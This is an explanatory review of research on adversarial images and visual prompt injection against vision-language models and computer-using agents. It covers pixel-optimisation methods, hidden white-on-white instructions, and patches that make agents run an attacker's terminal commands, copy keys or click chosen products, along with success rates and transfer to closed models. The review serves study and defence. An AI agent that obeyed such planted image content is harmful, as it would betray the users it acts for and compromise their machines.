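On Qwen2.5-VL, VMA worked far better than PGD with the original question but was nearly useless with unrelated ones. Its images seem to fit one question very closely.

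The researchers looked for an explanation in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next one. As a PGD search went on, some parts of the network drew more on the image and less on the question. This pattern held for new questions on which the attack still worked, but not for those on which it failed. Changing the question can't change the answer much if the question contributes little to it, so the researchers added a term to the loss that penalises the image whenever the average attention to image tokens isn't sufficiently larger than the average attention to text tokens.

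The paper also tested whether attention causes the success, rather than only correlating with it, by removing the new attention term. On InternVL-2.5, success with unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%. The full method also calculates each image on three wordings of the question instead of one, but giving PGD the same extra wordings only raised its success with unrelated questions from 1.2% to 12.2%, so most of the improvement comes from the attention term.

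Bailey and colleagues achieved persistence in 2023 without any such term by averaging over tens of thousands of instructions in searches that could last 12 hours. In *Attention Hijacking*, using more than three wordings made the results slightly worse, but its searches ran for only 300 steps. The two results are compatible if more questions help only when the search is long enough to find an image that works for all of them.

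Longer targets remain harder. The researchers tried to make InternVL-2.5 output lists of random words, in which the earlier words don't make the later ones more likely. With the original question, they succeeded more than 90% of the time for lists of up to 60 words. The success rate fell as the lists grew towards 100 words, especially with unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues also list long outputs as a limitation of their method.

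### Imitating a written prompt

A fixed output is a poor substitute for an instruction, because an instruction affects different answers in different ways. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Questions about nearby landmarks or the nearest river should then get answers that fit Rome, while arithmetic questions should get their usual answers. Writing a target answer for every possible question would be laborious, but a single written prompt stating the false fact produces all of them.

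Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make an image equivalent to a prompt. A prompt reaches the language model as a list of vectors, so they adjusted the image's pixels to try to make the image encoder produce the same vectors. This failed because vectors from pictures lie in a different region of the space from vectors from words, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Changing the pixels moved the image's vectors within their own region, but not close enough to the prompt's vectors to affect the model's behaviour much. Bailey and colleagues got the same result in informal tests.

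Their solution was to match the prompt's effect on the output instead of its vectors:

1. Give the model an ordinary picture, the written prompt and a question, and record the probability of every possible token at each position in the answer.
2. Take the prompt away, put in the altered picture, and calculate the probabilities again for the same question.
3. Adjust the pixels to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first, and repeat this over many questions.

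If p(v) is the probability of token v with the prompt and p′(v) its probability with the altered picture, the loss at one position is

−[p(v₁) log p′(v₁) + p(v₂) log p′(v₂) + …]

with one term for every token in the vocabulary. When a single token has all the probability, this becomes the loss for a fixed text.

The full set of probabilities matters because the model answers most questions the same way with or without the prompt. Asked for the capital of the United States, it outputs "Washington" either way, so the text alone gives the attacker nothing to imitate. But the prompt might lower the probability of "Washington" from 98% to 96% and slightly raise that of "Rome", and the attacker can imitate those shifts. Bailey and colleagues used the same 52,000 general instructions as before, plus 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence, presumably because such requests reveal the prompt's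 content most directly.

They tested the images with 20 questions whose answers depend on where the Eiffel Tower is, and judged the answers by hand. The table compares the results with those for the fixed sentence.

| Budget | Fixed sentence | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not reported | 70% |
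| No limit | 100% | 85% |
| The written prompt itself | not applicable | 100% |

There were only 20 questions, so 5% is a single answer. A budget of 64/255 lets each pixel value change by about a quarter of its full range, which is plainly visible. These results show that a picture can stand in for a written prompt, but they don't show that this works when the picture is nearly unchanged. The columns probably differ because the fixed sentence requires the same response to every question, while the false fact requires a response suited to each one.

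When the imitation worked, the model's answers went beyond what the prompt said. LLaVA answered that the river beside the Eiffel Tower was the Tiber, although the prompt mentioned Rome and the Colosseum but no river. The language model drew on its own knowledge to connect Rome with the Tiber, as it would have done after reading the false statement.

The fixed-sentence images didn't work on models that Bailey and colleagues had left out of the calculation. Images made for LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another openly published VLM, and vice versa. An image calculated on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded on those two 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on BLIP-2. It did lower BLIP-2's loss from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so it made the sentence more probable, but not enough for the model to output it. In 2026, *Attention Hijacking* also found only weak transfer between models,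 both for its own images and for those from PGD and VMA.

### Slanted answers about a correctly described picture

In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried to make images that would control how a model talks about a picture without stopping it from describing the picture. In one example, a user asks LLaVA about a chart of a company's share price. Depending on the perturbation, the answer is optimistic or pessimistic, or includes an advertisement, but it is always about the chart.

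The researchers did this by changing the target texts. For each of 15 pictures, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions, then answer each one with a particular slant, such as a positive tone or a Republican viewpoint. They used 40% of these questions and answers to calculate the perturbation with PGD and kept the rest for testing. Every target text was a sensible answer to its question, so the targets had only the picture and the slant in common.

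The table shows the share of answers that had the intended slant, both for images altered within a budget of 32/255 and for unaltered images paired with a written instruction.

| Aim | MiniGPT-4, written | MiniGPT-4, image | LLaVA, written | LLaVA, image | InstructBLIP, written | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 61% | 44% | 68% | 41% | 36% | 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% | 33% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 18% |
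| Informal style | 60% | 18% | 2% | 36% | 99% | 21% |
| Answers in Spanish | 79% | 80% | 1% | 21% | 1% | 37% |
| Republican viewpoint | 22% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 13% | 27% |
| Democratic viewpoint | 15% | 38% | 37% | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Advertising an investment | 36% | 51% | 9% | 33% | 1% | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the images as comparable to written instructions across all twelve of their aims. The results vary a great deal between models and aims. For example, InstructBLIP gave negative answers 26% of the time with no attack, and less often when shown the image meant to make it more negative.

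In many cases the images worked better than the written instruction. Bailey and colleagues' method could hardly achieve this, because it copies what the model does when the prompt is present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some abilities of the underlying language models, and that the images restored them. For example, LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when asked to, although its language model could write Spanish. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that part of the images' advantage comes from how badly these models followed written instructions.

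There is stronger evidence that the models still described the pictures correctly. ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that had the same limit on pixel changes but aimed for a fixed set of texts unrelated to the picture, and none of its answers were relevant. Whether a model still recognises what is in a picture therefore depends on what the attacker trained the image to produce, as well as on the size of the pixel changes.

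However, the image encoder's output changed a lot. MiniGPT-4's vectors for the original and altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.57, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.54 between two unrelated pictures and 0.69 between a picture and a copy with ordinary edits such as blurring or compression. The language model could still answer questions about the altered pictures, so the similarity score evidently misses much of the information the model uses.

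Fainter perturbations had a weaker effect. At 16/255, 26% of MiniGPT-4's answers had the positive tone, compared with 44% at 32/255 and 8% for the unaltered pictures in that test.

### Does the model read a command?

An attacker can also write an instruction on the picture. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, added a white margin to the top of 500 pictures and printed an instruction there to ignore the user's request and do another task, such as describing a chair when the user had asked about the colour of a ribbon. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model's weights.

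GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, ignored the user's task and correctly carried out the one printed in the picture in 15.8% of cases. Google's Gemini did so in 6.6%, and LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 in under 2%. Models that read text in pictures more accurately also followed the printed instructions more often (correlation 0.861). Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the connection makes sense because a model has to read an instruction to follow it.

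Optimised noise doesn't depend on a model's ability to read text in pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP could not recognise words in pictures even when the text was black on a white background, so instructions in faint lettering did nothing. Their perturbations still worked on all three models. Bailey and colleagues' images failed on other models, which also suggests that the noise doesn't work as text. A printed sentence means the same thing to every model that can read it, whereas these images depended on the weights used to calculate them.

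An image that forces a fixed output raises the probability of each target token directly, without needing to contain an instruction. When an image imitates a prompt, the model answers much as it would after reading that prompt, but similar outputs don't prove that the same process took place inside the model. It would therefore be misleading to describe these perturbations as containing a hidden sentence that the model reads.

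The distinction isn't absolute, because an optimiser can end up producing words. When Bailey and colleagues let the position of their altered square vary, recognisable objects and text began to appear in it, though the researchers had not tried to produce either. A pattern that has to work anywhere in the picture can't depend on lining up with particular patches, and legible text may be one of the patterns that still work when moved.

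Instructions written in an image are a more serious problem with newer models, which read small and faint text much better. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports tests by the security company DeepKeep on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep hid instructions in images, for example as white text on a white background, and put the images in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker.

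DeepKeep says all four models were susceptible, to different degrees, but the article gives no success rates. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem, so its tests are better evidence that such attacks can happen than of how often they succeed. Kimura and colleagues give precise figures, but for models from 2023.

Faint text and optimised noise are also hard to detect for different reasons. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the filters used in practice against prompt injection check the text a model receives, but not the pixels of the accompanying picture. A filter could also transcribe and check any writing in the picture, though DeepKeep reports that slanting or distorting the letters defeated transcription while the models could still read them. Some pictures show their text only after software has shrunk them, so the filter would have to check the same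 version that the model receives. Optimised noise may contain no writing to transcribe.

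## Can such an image take control of an agent that operates a computer?

Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA write a correctly formatted command to send an email, but they gave the altered picture directly to the model, and no software executed the command. In a computer-operating agent, a VLM reads screenshots and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands that software carries out, so a wrong output can delete a file or buy the wrong product. But the attacker can't give the picture directly to the agent, so it has to be on the screen while the agent is working. The model's output also has to be something the agent's software can execute.

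### The agent's loop

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate Windows. These agents repeat four steps until the user's task is finished:

1. **Screenshot.** Software captures everything on the screen.
2. **Screen parser.** A separate program finds the buttons, icons and pieces of text, draws a numbered box around each one, and writes a list of them with their positions.
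3. **VLM.** The model receives the screenshot with its boxes, the parser's list, the user's request, the developer's general instructions and a record of earlier steps. It writes some reasoning, a plan and the next action.
4. **Action.** Other software looks in that text for commands in a fixed format and executes them. The screen changes, and the loop starts again.

Each step limits the attacker. Someone who posts a picture on social media controls the pixels of that picture, but not the rest of the screenshot. The parser may draw a box across the picture and cover part of the perturbation. The parser also provides no usable gradient, so the attacker can't include it in the calculation. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran the parser first, chose a region without boxes, and calculated the perturbation on a screenshot that already had its boxes. They regularly checked whether the changes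 caused the parser to draw new boxes there, and they never did. The agent's software also resizes the screenshot for the VLM, so they included an approximation of that resizing in the calculation.

At the third step, the picture competes with a lot of text that the attacker doesn't control. The model received about 4,000 tokens of text with a desktop screenshot and 5,200 with a social media page. At the last step, a command with a small formatting mistake may do nothing.

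The researchers used PGD and a loss over a target text, as in attacks on chat models. The target text was a short, complete program in the agent's command format, so the model didn't have to work out the harmful steps itself. They used two programs: a 33-token one meant to overload the computer's memory, and a 52-token one that opened a website of the attacker's choice.

### One screen or many

The tests ran in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. Most used an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an openly published VLM. The altered region, or patch, was either the centre of a desktop background or the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. It covered about one-seventh of the screenshot, and no pixel value could change by more than 25 on the 0–255 scale. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the target program exactly.

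The table shows the results at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Software divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, if only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 90% and 10%, these become about 99% and 1%. At 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The ranges cover both programs and both locations, except in the last two rows, which cover one program on the desktop.

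| How the patch was made | What it was tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one task and one screen | The same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
| For one task and one screen | New tasks, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| For one task and one screen | Same task, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| For 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| For 12 tasks and 12 screens | New tasks, new screens and a new parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
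| For three models at once | Those models, new tasks and new screens | 100% | 93–96% |
| For three models at once | A fourth model | 0% | 0% |

A patch made for one screen often worked with new tasks but never on a new screen. This is probably because a new task changes only a few words among thousands, while a new screen changes both the picture around the patch and the parser's list. Nothing in the search ruled out a perturbation that worked only with icons in particular places.

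Averaging the loss over many screens makes the search favor pixel changes that work across them. Suppose one change lowers the loss by 4 on one screen but raises it by 1 on each of eleven others. The average rises by about 0.6, so the search rejects the change. A different change that lowers the loss by 1 on all twelve screens lowers the average by 1, so the search keeps it. The researchers had 144 combinations of 12 tasks and 12 screens, and used eight random ones at each step. The search took 20,000 steps for the desktop and 28,000 for the social media page, compared with at most 600 and 3,000 for a single combination.

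The remaining failures at temperature 1 come from the length of the target, since one wrong token spoils the match, as with a fixed output from a chat model. A lower temperature doesn't protect the user, and the agents themselves worked poorly at temperature 1. When the researchers asked the agent to go to Bluesky and summarise the latest posts at that setting, it failed to reach the site in four of five runs.

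That request was part of a separate test, in which the agent encountered the patch only after opening a browser and finding the website. By then its record of earlier steps had grown, and the attacker can't predict the contents of that record. On new screens at temperature 0, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with the memory program and 42% with the website program. The 100% rate in the table therefore applies to an agent that encounters the patch at the start of its task.

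The new screens were also fairly similar to the old ones. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the other posts changed but the altered post always came first. These tests show that a patch can work when its surroundings change, but they give little evidence about what happens when the patch itself moves.

Aichberger and colleagues calculated the patch on three Llama 3.2 models, which were both 11-billion-parameter versions and the 90-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. The patch never worked on the fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter version without that training, even though it belongs to the same family. It only made the target program slightly more probable.

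### From the right text to a changed computer

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's output matched the target text, assuming that the agent's software would then run the program in it. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that runs whatever code the model writes, but later work shows that it doesn't hold for every agent. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether the model produced the target text, whether the agent's software recognised it as the intended action, and whether the computer had changed as the attacker wanted. The intended changes included copying a private key, editing a settings file and stopping a service.

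Researchers calculated a separate patch for each of five openly published models, placed the patches on web pages they controlled, and ran 120 cases per model.

| Model | Target text produced | Action recognised | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
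| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the target text every time, but the attack never changed anything on the computer. In live runs, this agent tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself. Other agents repeatedly inspected the page, wrote malformed commands or returned to the user's task. Differences in measurement probably also explain some of the drop between the first two columns. *AgentHijack* describes the first count as an offline measurement, while the other two come from live web pages, where browser rendering and compression altered the patch.

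The successful runs are more worrying than the average suggests. In one, a user asked for help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command, copied the file, and then continued with the installation, so the user could have seen the task completed as requested. However, all the harmless tasks in the main tests already involved opening a terminal and entering a command, so an agent booking a flight may be harder to divert.

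The patches' success also depended heavily on their position. They produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the exact position used in the calculation, but in none of 96 attempts at eight shifted positions. This would be a serious obstacle on a real website, where a patch moves whenever someone scrolls, resizes the window or adds an item above it.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tried to remove that obstacle for agents that shop or make bookings in a browser. The attacker controls one product picture or profile photograph and wants the agent to click on that item. This is difficult because the agent refers to items by labels that change. If the attacker's product has the label 3 today and 7 tomorrow, a picture that always produces "click 3" will make the agent click on someone else's product tomorrow.

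The researchers therefore rebuilt the page many times during the calculation, with the altered picture in different places and next to different competitors. Each time, they changed the target to the item's label on that version of the page. They also traced which parts of the model's output the agent's software used and left the rest out of the loss, which removed 87.4% of the target tokens on average.

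With a budget of 16/255, the agents clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest of three earlier attacks. Han and colleagues counted only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have chosen a different item. They followed one agent to the end of each task. It clicked on the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%, so it rarely reconsidered after clicking. The attack was least successful on home-services websites, where the pictures are smaller.

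These figures are close to the best case for an attacker. The researchers had the weights of each model and the code of each agent, and they measured the 91.9% on page versions they had used to calculate the pictures. The models included LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which are much older than the best models of 2026.

The attack also requires a smaller change in the agent's behavior than the one in *AgentHijack*. A shopping agent is about to click on some product anyway, so the image only has to change which one. In *AgentHijack*, the image has to make the agent run an unrelated terminal command instead of its next step. This difference may explain much of the gap between 91.9% and 20.3%.

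### Misleading an agent through a description

An attacker can also mislead the agent about what is on the page instead of giving it commands. Wu, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), using 200 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-advertising and discussion websites. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change each pixel value in one picture by up to 16/256. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. Some attacks aimed to make the agent report a wrong colour or price, and others to make it put the seller's product in the basket or leave a comment.

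Many of these agents used a second, smaller model to write a caption for every picture, because captions helped the main model with its tasks. The captioning model's weights were public, so an attacker could calculate a picture that made it write a false caption, even when the main model was a commercial one with secret weights.

The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the middle rows, the researchers had no access to the weights of any part of the agent, so they calculated the picture using four public image encoders. They moved the picture's vector towards the attacker's text and away from a text they wanted to suppress.

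| What the attacker altered | False captions | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, with captions from the public model | 92% | 31% |
| Picture, with captions from GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| Picture, with no captions | – | 10% |
| Written text in the listing | – | 40% |

A false caption often failed to change the agent's actions because GPT-4o also received the screenshot. An agent based on the older GPT-4V was easier to mislead, and the caption attack succeeded in up to 67% of cases. Written text worked better on GPT-4o than any altered picture, but it is also easier for a person to notice.

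The success rate without captions was low partly because the picture occupied so little of the screen. In a simplified test, Wu and colleagues placed a picture 128 pixels wide in a screenshot 2,048 pixels wide, next to text that described the original content. The attack succeeded 13% of the time. With a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot, it succeeded 38% of the time. They suggest that mobile apps could be more vulnerable because one picture may fill much of the screen.

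They also studied agents that check their own work, including a design in which a second component reviews what the agent has done and can send it back to try again. This check helped only when the altered picture couldn't influence it. The caption attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the reviewing component received an accurate caption, but rose to 36% when it received the false one, because the component then accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones.

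Aichberger and colleagues' method gives the attacker more precise control because the model writes out a finished program. Wu and colleagues' method is less precise but works on agents whose main model is secret, as long as another part of the agent is public or resembles a public model. Both studies ensured that the agent saw the image, so their success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never sees it.

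### How serious is the threat?

Aichberger and colleagues argue that an attack can be dangerous even if it almost never works. If agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but one in a million is an illustration and not an estimate. The real rate is a product of three factors:

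share of agents that see the picture × share of those that run a suitable model × success rate when both conditions hold

Suppose one agent in 1,000 sees the picture, one in 100 of those runs a suitable model, and the attack then works 40% of the time. The overall rate is four in a million, or 1,200 computers among 300 million users. The argument therefore holds even if the first two rates are quite low, as long as neither is zero.

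The share of suitable models could be close to zero for the agents most people use. The most popular chatbots run on models with secret weights, and if the most popular agents do too, an attacker can't calculate a patch for them directly. A patch might still work on them, but the test on the fourth Llama model doesn't establish how often. None of its roughly 9,200 outputs was a success, which is good evidence against a success rate of several per cent but can't rule out one in a million. For now, the argument from scale applies best to agents built on a few widely used public models.

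The same paper suggests that an image could spread by itself. An agent that sees an altered post would share it, other agents would see the copy and share it again, and each could do further damage. In Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, Yarin Gal, one of the researchers, describes an altered picture of Taylor Swift that makes an agent repost it and send out the user's passwords.

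*MIP against Agent* calls this mechanism the "first demonstration" of a computer worm for such agents, which overstates it. No patch in its experiments made an agent share anything, and the paper leaves the systematic study of self-spreading images to future work. Such an image would keep spreading only if each hijacked agent led, on average, to more than one other being hijacked. In a hypothetical case where 20 agents see each shared copy, 10% of them run a suitable model, and the attack works 40% of the time, each hijacked agent leads to 0.8 others and the spread dies out. If half of them run a suitable model, each leads to four others and the number grows quickly. A worm would therefore depend heavily on many people using the same public model. It would also need a patch that still works after a website has processed it and placed it somewhere else on the page.

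In September 2025, Scientific American reported that no case was known outside experiments. That still appears to be true in October 2026 for images with calculated pixel changes, but people now publish written instructions on real websites that are aimed at agents. The security group Unit 42 reported such cases in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the group documented 22 techniques for constructing such instructions, and one case aimed to get an advertisement past an automated review.

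Google searched a large public archive of web pages for known attacks of this kind. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google considered them unlikely to succeed. Most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the search left out social media, one of the places where Aichberger and colleagues expect altered images to appear. A search for written instructions would also probably miss faint changes to pixels, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried.

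A simpler reason to expect few such attacks is that written instructions are easier to produce than calculated pixel changes. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, a July 2026 report by Sood, describes an image file that could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Like DeepKeep's tests, this was a demonstration by researchers.

Written attacks also work on recent commercial models. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, used an automated method that improves its written instructions over up to ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, counting a case as a success only if the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. A fixed, handwritten instruction succeeded in 4% and 0% of cases, respectively. Attackers who can get such results without access to any model's weights have little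 reason to calculate pixel changes, unless the words would be noticed or filtered out.

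## Does an image made for one model work on another?

The companies behind the most popular chatbots keep their models' weights secret, and estimating gradients from a model's outputs takes many queries. An attacker can instead calculate the image on one or more public models, called surrogates, and then give it to the closed model. The attacker doesn't have to query the closed model while making the image, so the company can't detect the attack until the finished image arrives. The risk to closed models therefore depends largely on how well images made on surrogates transfer, meaning how well they work on other models.

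The results for VLMs seem to contradict each other. Bailey and colleagues' images and Aichberger and colleagues' patches never worked on models that weren't used to calculate them. But in 2025 another group reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, a closed model.

### Transfer between classifiers

How well adversarial images transfer between classifiers depends on the pair of networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, and also on the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports success rates from 9% to nearly 100% for eleven black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. The lowest rate came from a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that has to work on every picture.

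Errors transfer between models more easily than chosen labels do. Suppose a second model's scores for a picture of a cat are 12 for "cat", 10 for "fox" and 2 for "truck". On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers "cat" by 10 and raises "truck" by 10. If it has only 40% of that effect on the second model, the scores become 8 for "cat", 10 for "fox" and 6 for "truck". The second model then outputs "fox", so the attack succeeds if the attacker wanted any wrong label but fails if the attacker wanted "truck".

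The same difference appears in VLMs even when the attacker has the right weights. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* attacked four public VLMs through their own image encoders, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. At least 93% of the attacks produced some wrong description, but only 2% to 41%, depending on the model, produced the one the attacker chose.

Attackers can improve transfer by calculating the image on the average loss of several surrogates. Each surrogate's gradient has a part that other models share and a part specific to that surrogate. The specific parts point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel in the average, and their length shrinks with the square root of the number of surrogates. If the specific part is three times as long as the shared part in one model, the two are equally long in the average of nine. More of the allowed pixel change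 then goes into changes that might work on other models. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this when they calculated their perturbations on ten classifiers.

Averaging across models only helps if the models have something in common. Classifiers trained on similar photographs do, because they learn many of the same features, including fragile ones. It is less clear what two VLMs have in common that would make both output the particular text an attacker wants.

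### A test on more than 40 VLMs

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 public VLMs, 18 of which they had built themselves. They looked for images that would make a model give answers its safety training is meant to prevent. Each image also had to be universal, meaning it worked with many different requests. They had good reason to expect these images to transfer, because adversarial images had transferred between classifiers and researchers had found strings of text that worked on several language models.

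The loss was the standard one for a target text, summed over all the requests and all the models under attack. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers.

The images always worked on the model used to calculate them, and each took fewer than 500 steps to find. They had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then calculated images on three different sets of eight vision-language models. Each image worked on all eight models in its set but on none outside it.

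They next tested transfer between four VLMs that started from identical weights, three of which received extra training data. An image made for the model without extra data raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. When a model had gone through its training data three times instead of once, an image made for the one-pass version raised its score to only about 40%, from 30% without an attack.

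Transfer became strong only when the researchers attacked eight close relatives of the target at once, which raised the score nearly to its maximum. One related model still resisted the attack. Its developers had trained the projection, which links the encoder to the language model, alone before training the two together. In the other models, both parts were trained together from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues take that exception as a sign that the projection is critical to transfer. That role would also explain why models with the same encoder and language model can respond differently to an image if different projections connect the two parts.

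They also suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. Their images had 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values with 256 possible settings each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Limiting changes to 16/255 per value would still leave up to 33 settings for each, and a number with about 1.2 million digits. By comparison, a text attack that did transfer chose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, so the number of combinations has at most 105 digits. With so many possible images, one image could contain a separate solution for each of eight models and nothing that works on a ninth. That fits their finding that attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

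The number of adjustable values in an image can't fully explain why some images fail to transfer, because images that fool classifiers also have a great many and often do transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable images. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say a different way of calculating the images might have given very different results.

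### Aiming at another picture

Most attacks that succeed against closed models don't use a language model to calculate the pixel changes. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a photograph of a child eating cake, and runs it and the picture to be altered through several public image encoders. The attacker then adjusts the pixels until the altered picture's vectors point in nearly the same direction as the target's. Because the target is also a picture, this method avoids the modality gap that stopped Bailey and colleagues from matching a written prompt.

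Early versions had limited success. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that a 2023 attack of this kind on Bard, then Google's chatbot, worked 22% of the time. They examined earlier images that had failed and found that the closed models often described them vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The models had detected the perturbation as something odd in the picture, but not as any particular object.

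The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a type of encoder trained to match pictures with captions. To improve transfer, they compared a different random crop of the altered picture with the target at every step. Without cropping, the altered picture came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, probably because the search had found details that mattered only to those encoders. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

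The table shows the results for 100 pictures. For the first three rows, the closed model wrote a caption for the altered picture and another for the target, and a language model scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. For the last two rows, people listed keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many of them the description matched.

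| Budget | What counted as success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Caption similarity above 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | Caption similarity above 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | Caption similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 16/255 | More than half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| 16/255 | Every keyword | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The 95% therefore means that GPT-4o's description usually had something in common with the target, but it was complete only 13% of the time. Still, the low threshold alone doesn't make an attack succeed, since the weakest earlier attacks scored between 0% and 2% on the same test.

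Models that write out their reasoning before answering resisted the attack no better. It succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and on Claude 3.7 it succeeded 35% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place entirely in text, after the same vision components have processed the image, so longer reasoning would not correct an error already in the vectors those components produce.

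Newer models have proved harder to fool with the same method. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with the same limit of 16/255 on pixel changes. A language model again judged the captions, and the paper also gives results for a much stricter threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the 2025 method succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4.

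Their own attack reached 54.3% and 17.7%. It matches a coarse version of the target first and adds detail later, so the early steps don't fit fine textures that affect only one surrogate. It also matches vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers as well as their final ones, choosing layers whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the attack. GPT-5.4 is clearly more resistant than GPT-4o to both methods, but the newer attack makes up much of the difference.

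No developer's models have been consistently the safest. Claude was the hardest target in 2025. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested several attacks on newer models with reasoning turned on. One attack came from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) and matches the vectors of both the whole image and smaller regions. It succeeded 27.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, 34.7% on Gemini 3 Flash and 51.1% on Claude Opus 4.6, making Claude the easiest target of the three. These percentages aren't comparable with the 17.7% above, because changing the threshold alone can change the result a lot. Neither paper tested models newer than May 2026.

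### A wrong description or a chosen instruction

In all of these tests on closed models, the user asked for a caption and the model still gave one, but it described the wrong picture. Schaeffer and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues, and Aichberger and colleagues wanted the model to produce a fixed sentence or a working command that had nothing to do with what the picture showed.

That difference explains much of the disagreement between the results. Any two good image encoders have to represent a child eating cake in a way that their language models can describe. If several encoders represent an altered picture as that scene, another encoder has a fair chance of doing the same, and its language model then describes the scene in its own words. But which image vectors make a model output an unrelated sentence depends on its projection and language model, and ordinary training gives different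 developers no reason to make those alike. The explanation fits both groups of studies, but they also differ in their models, budgets and judges, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the attacker's goal.

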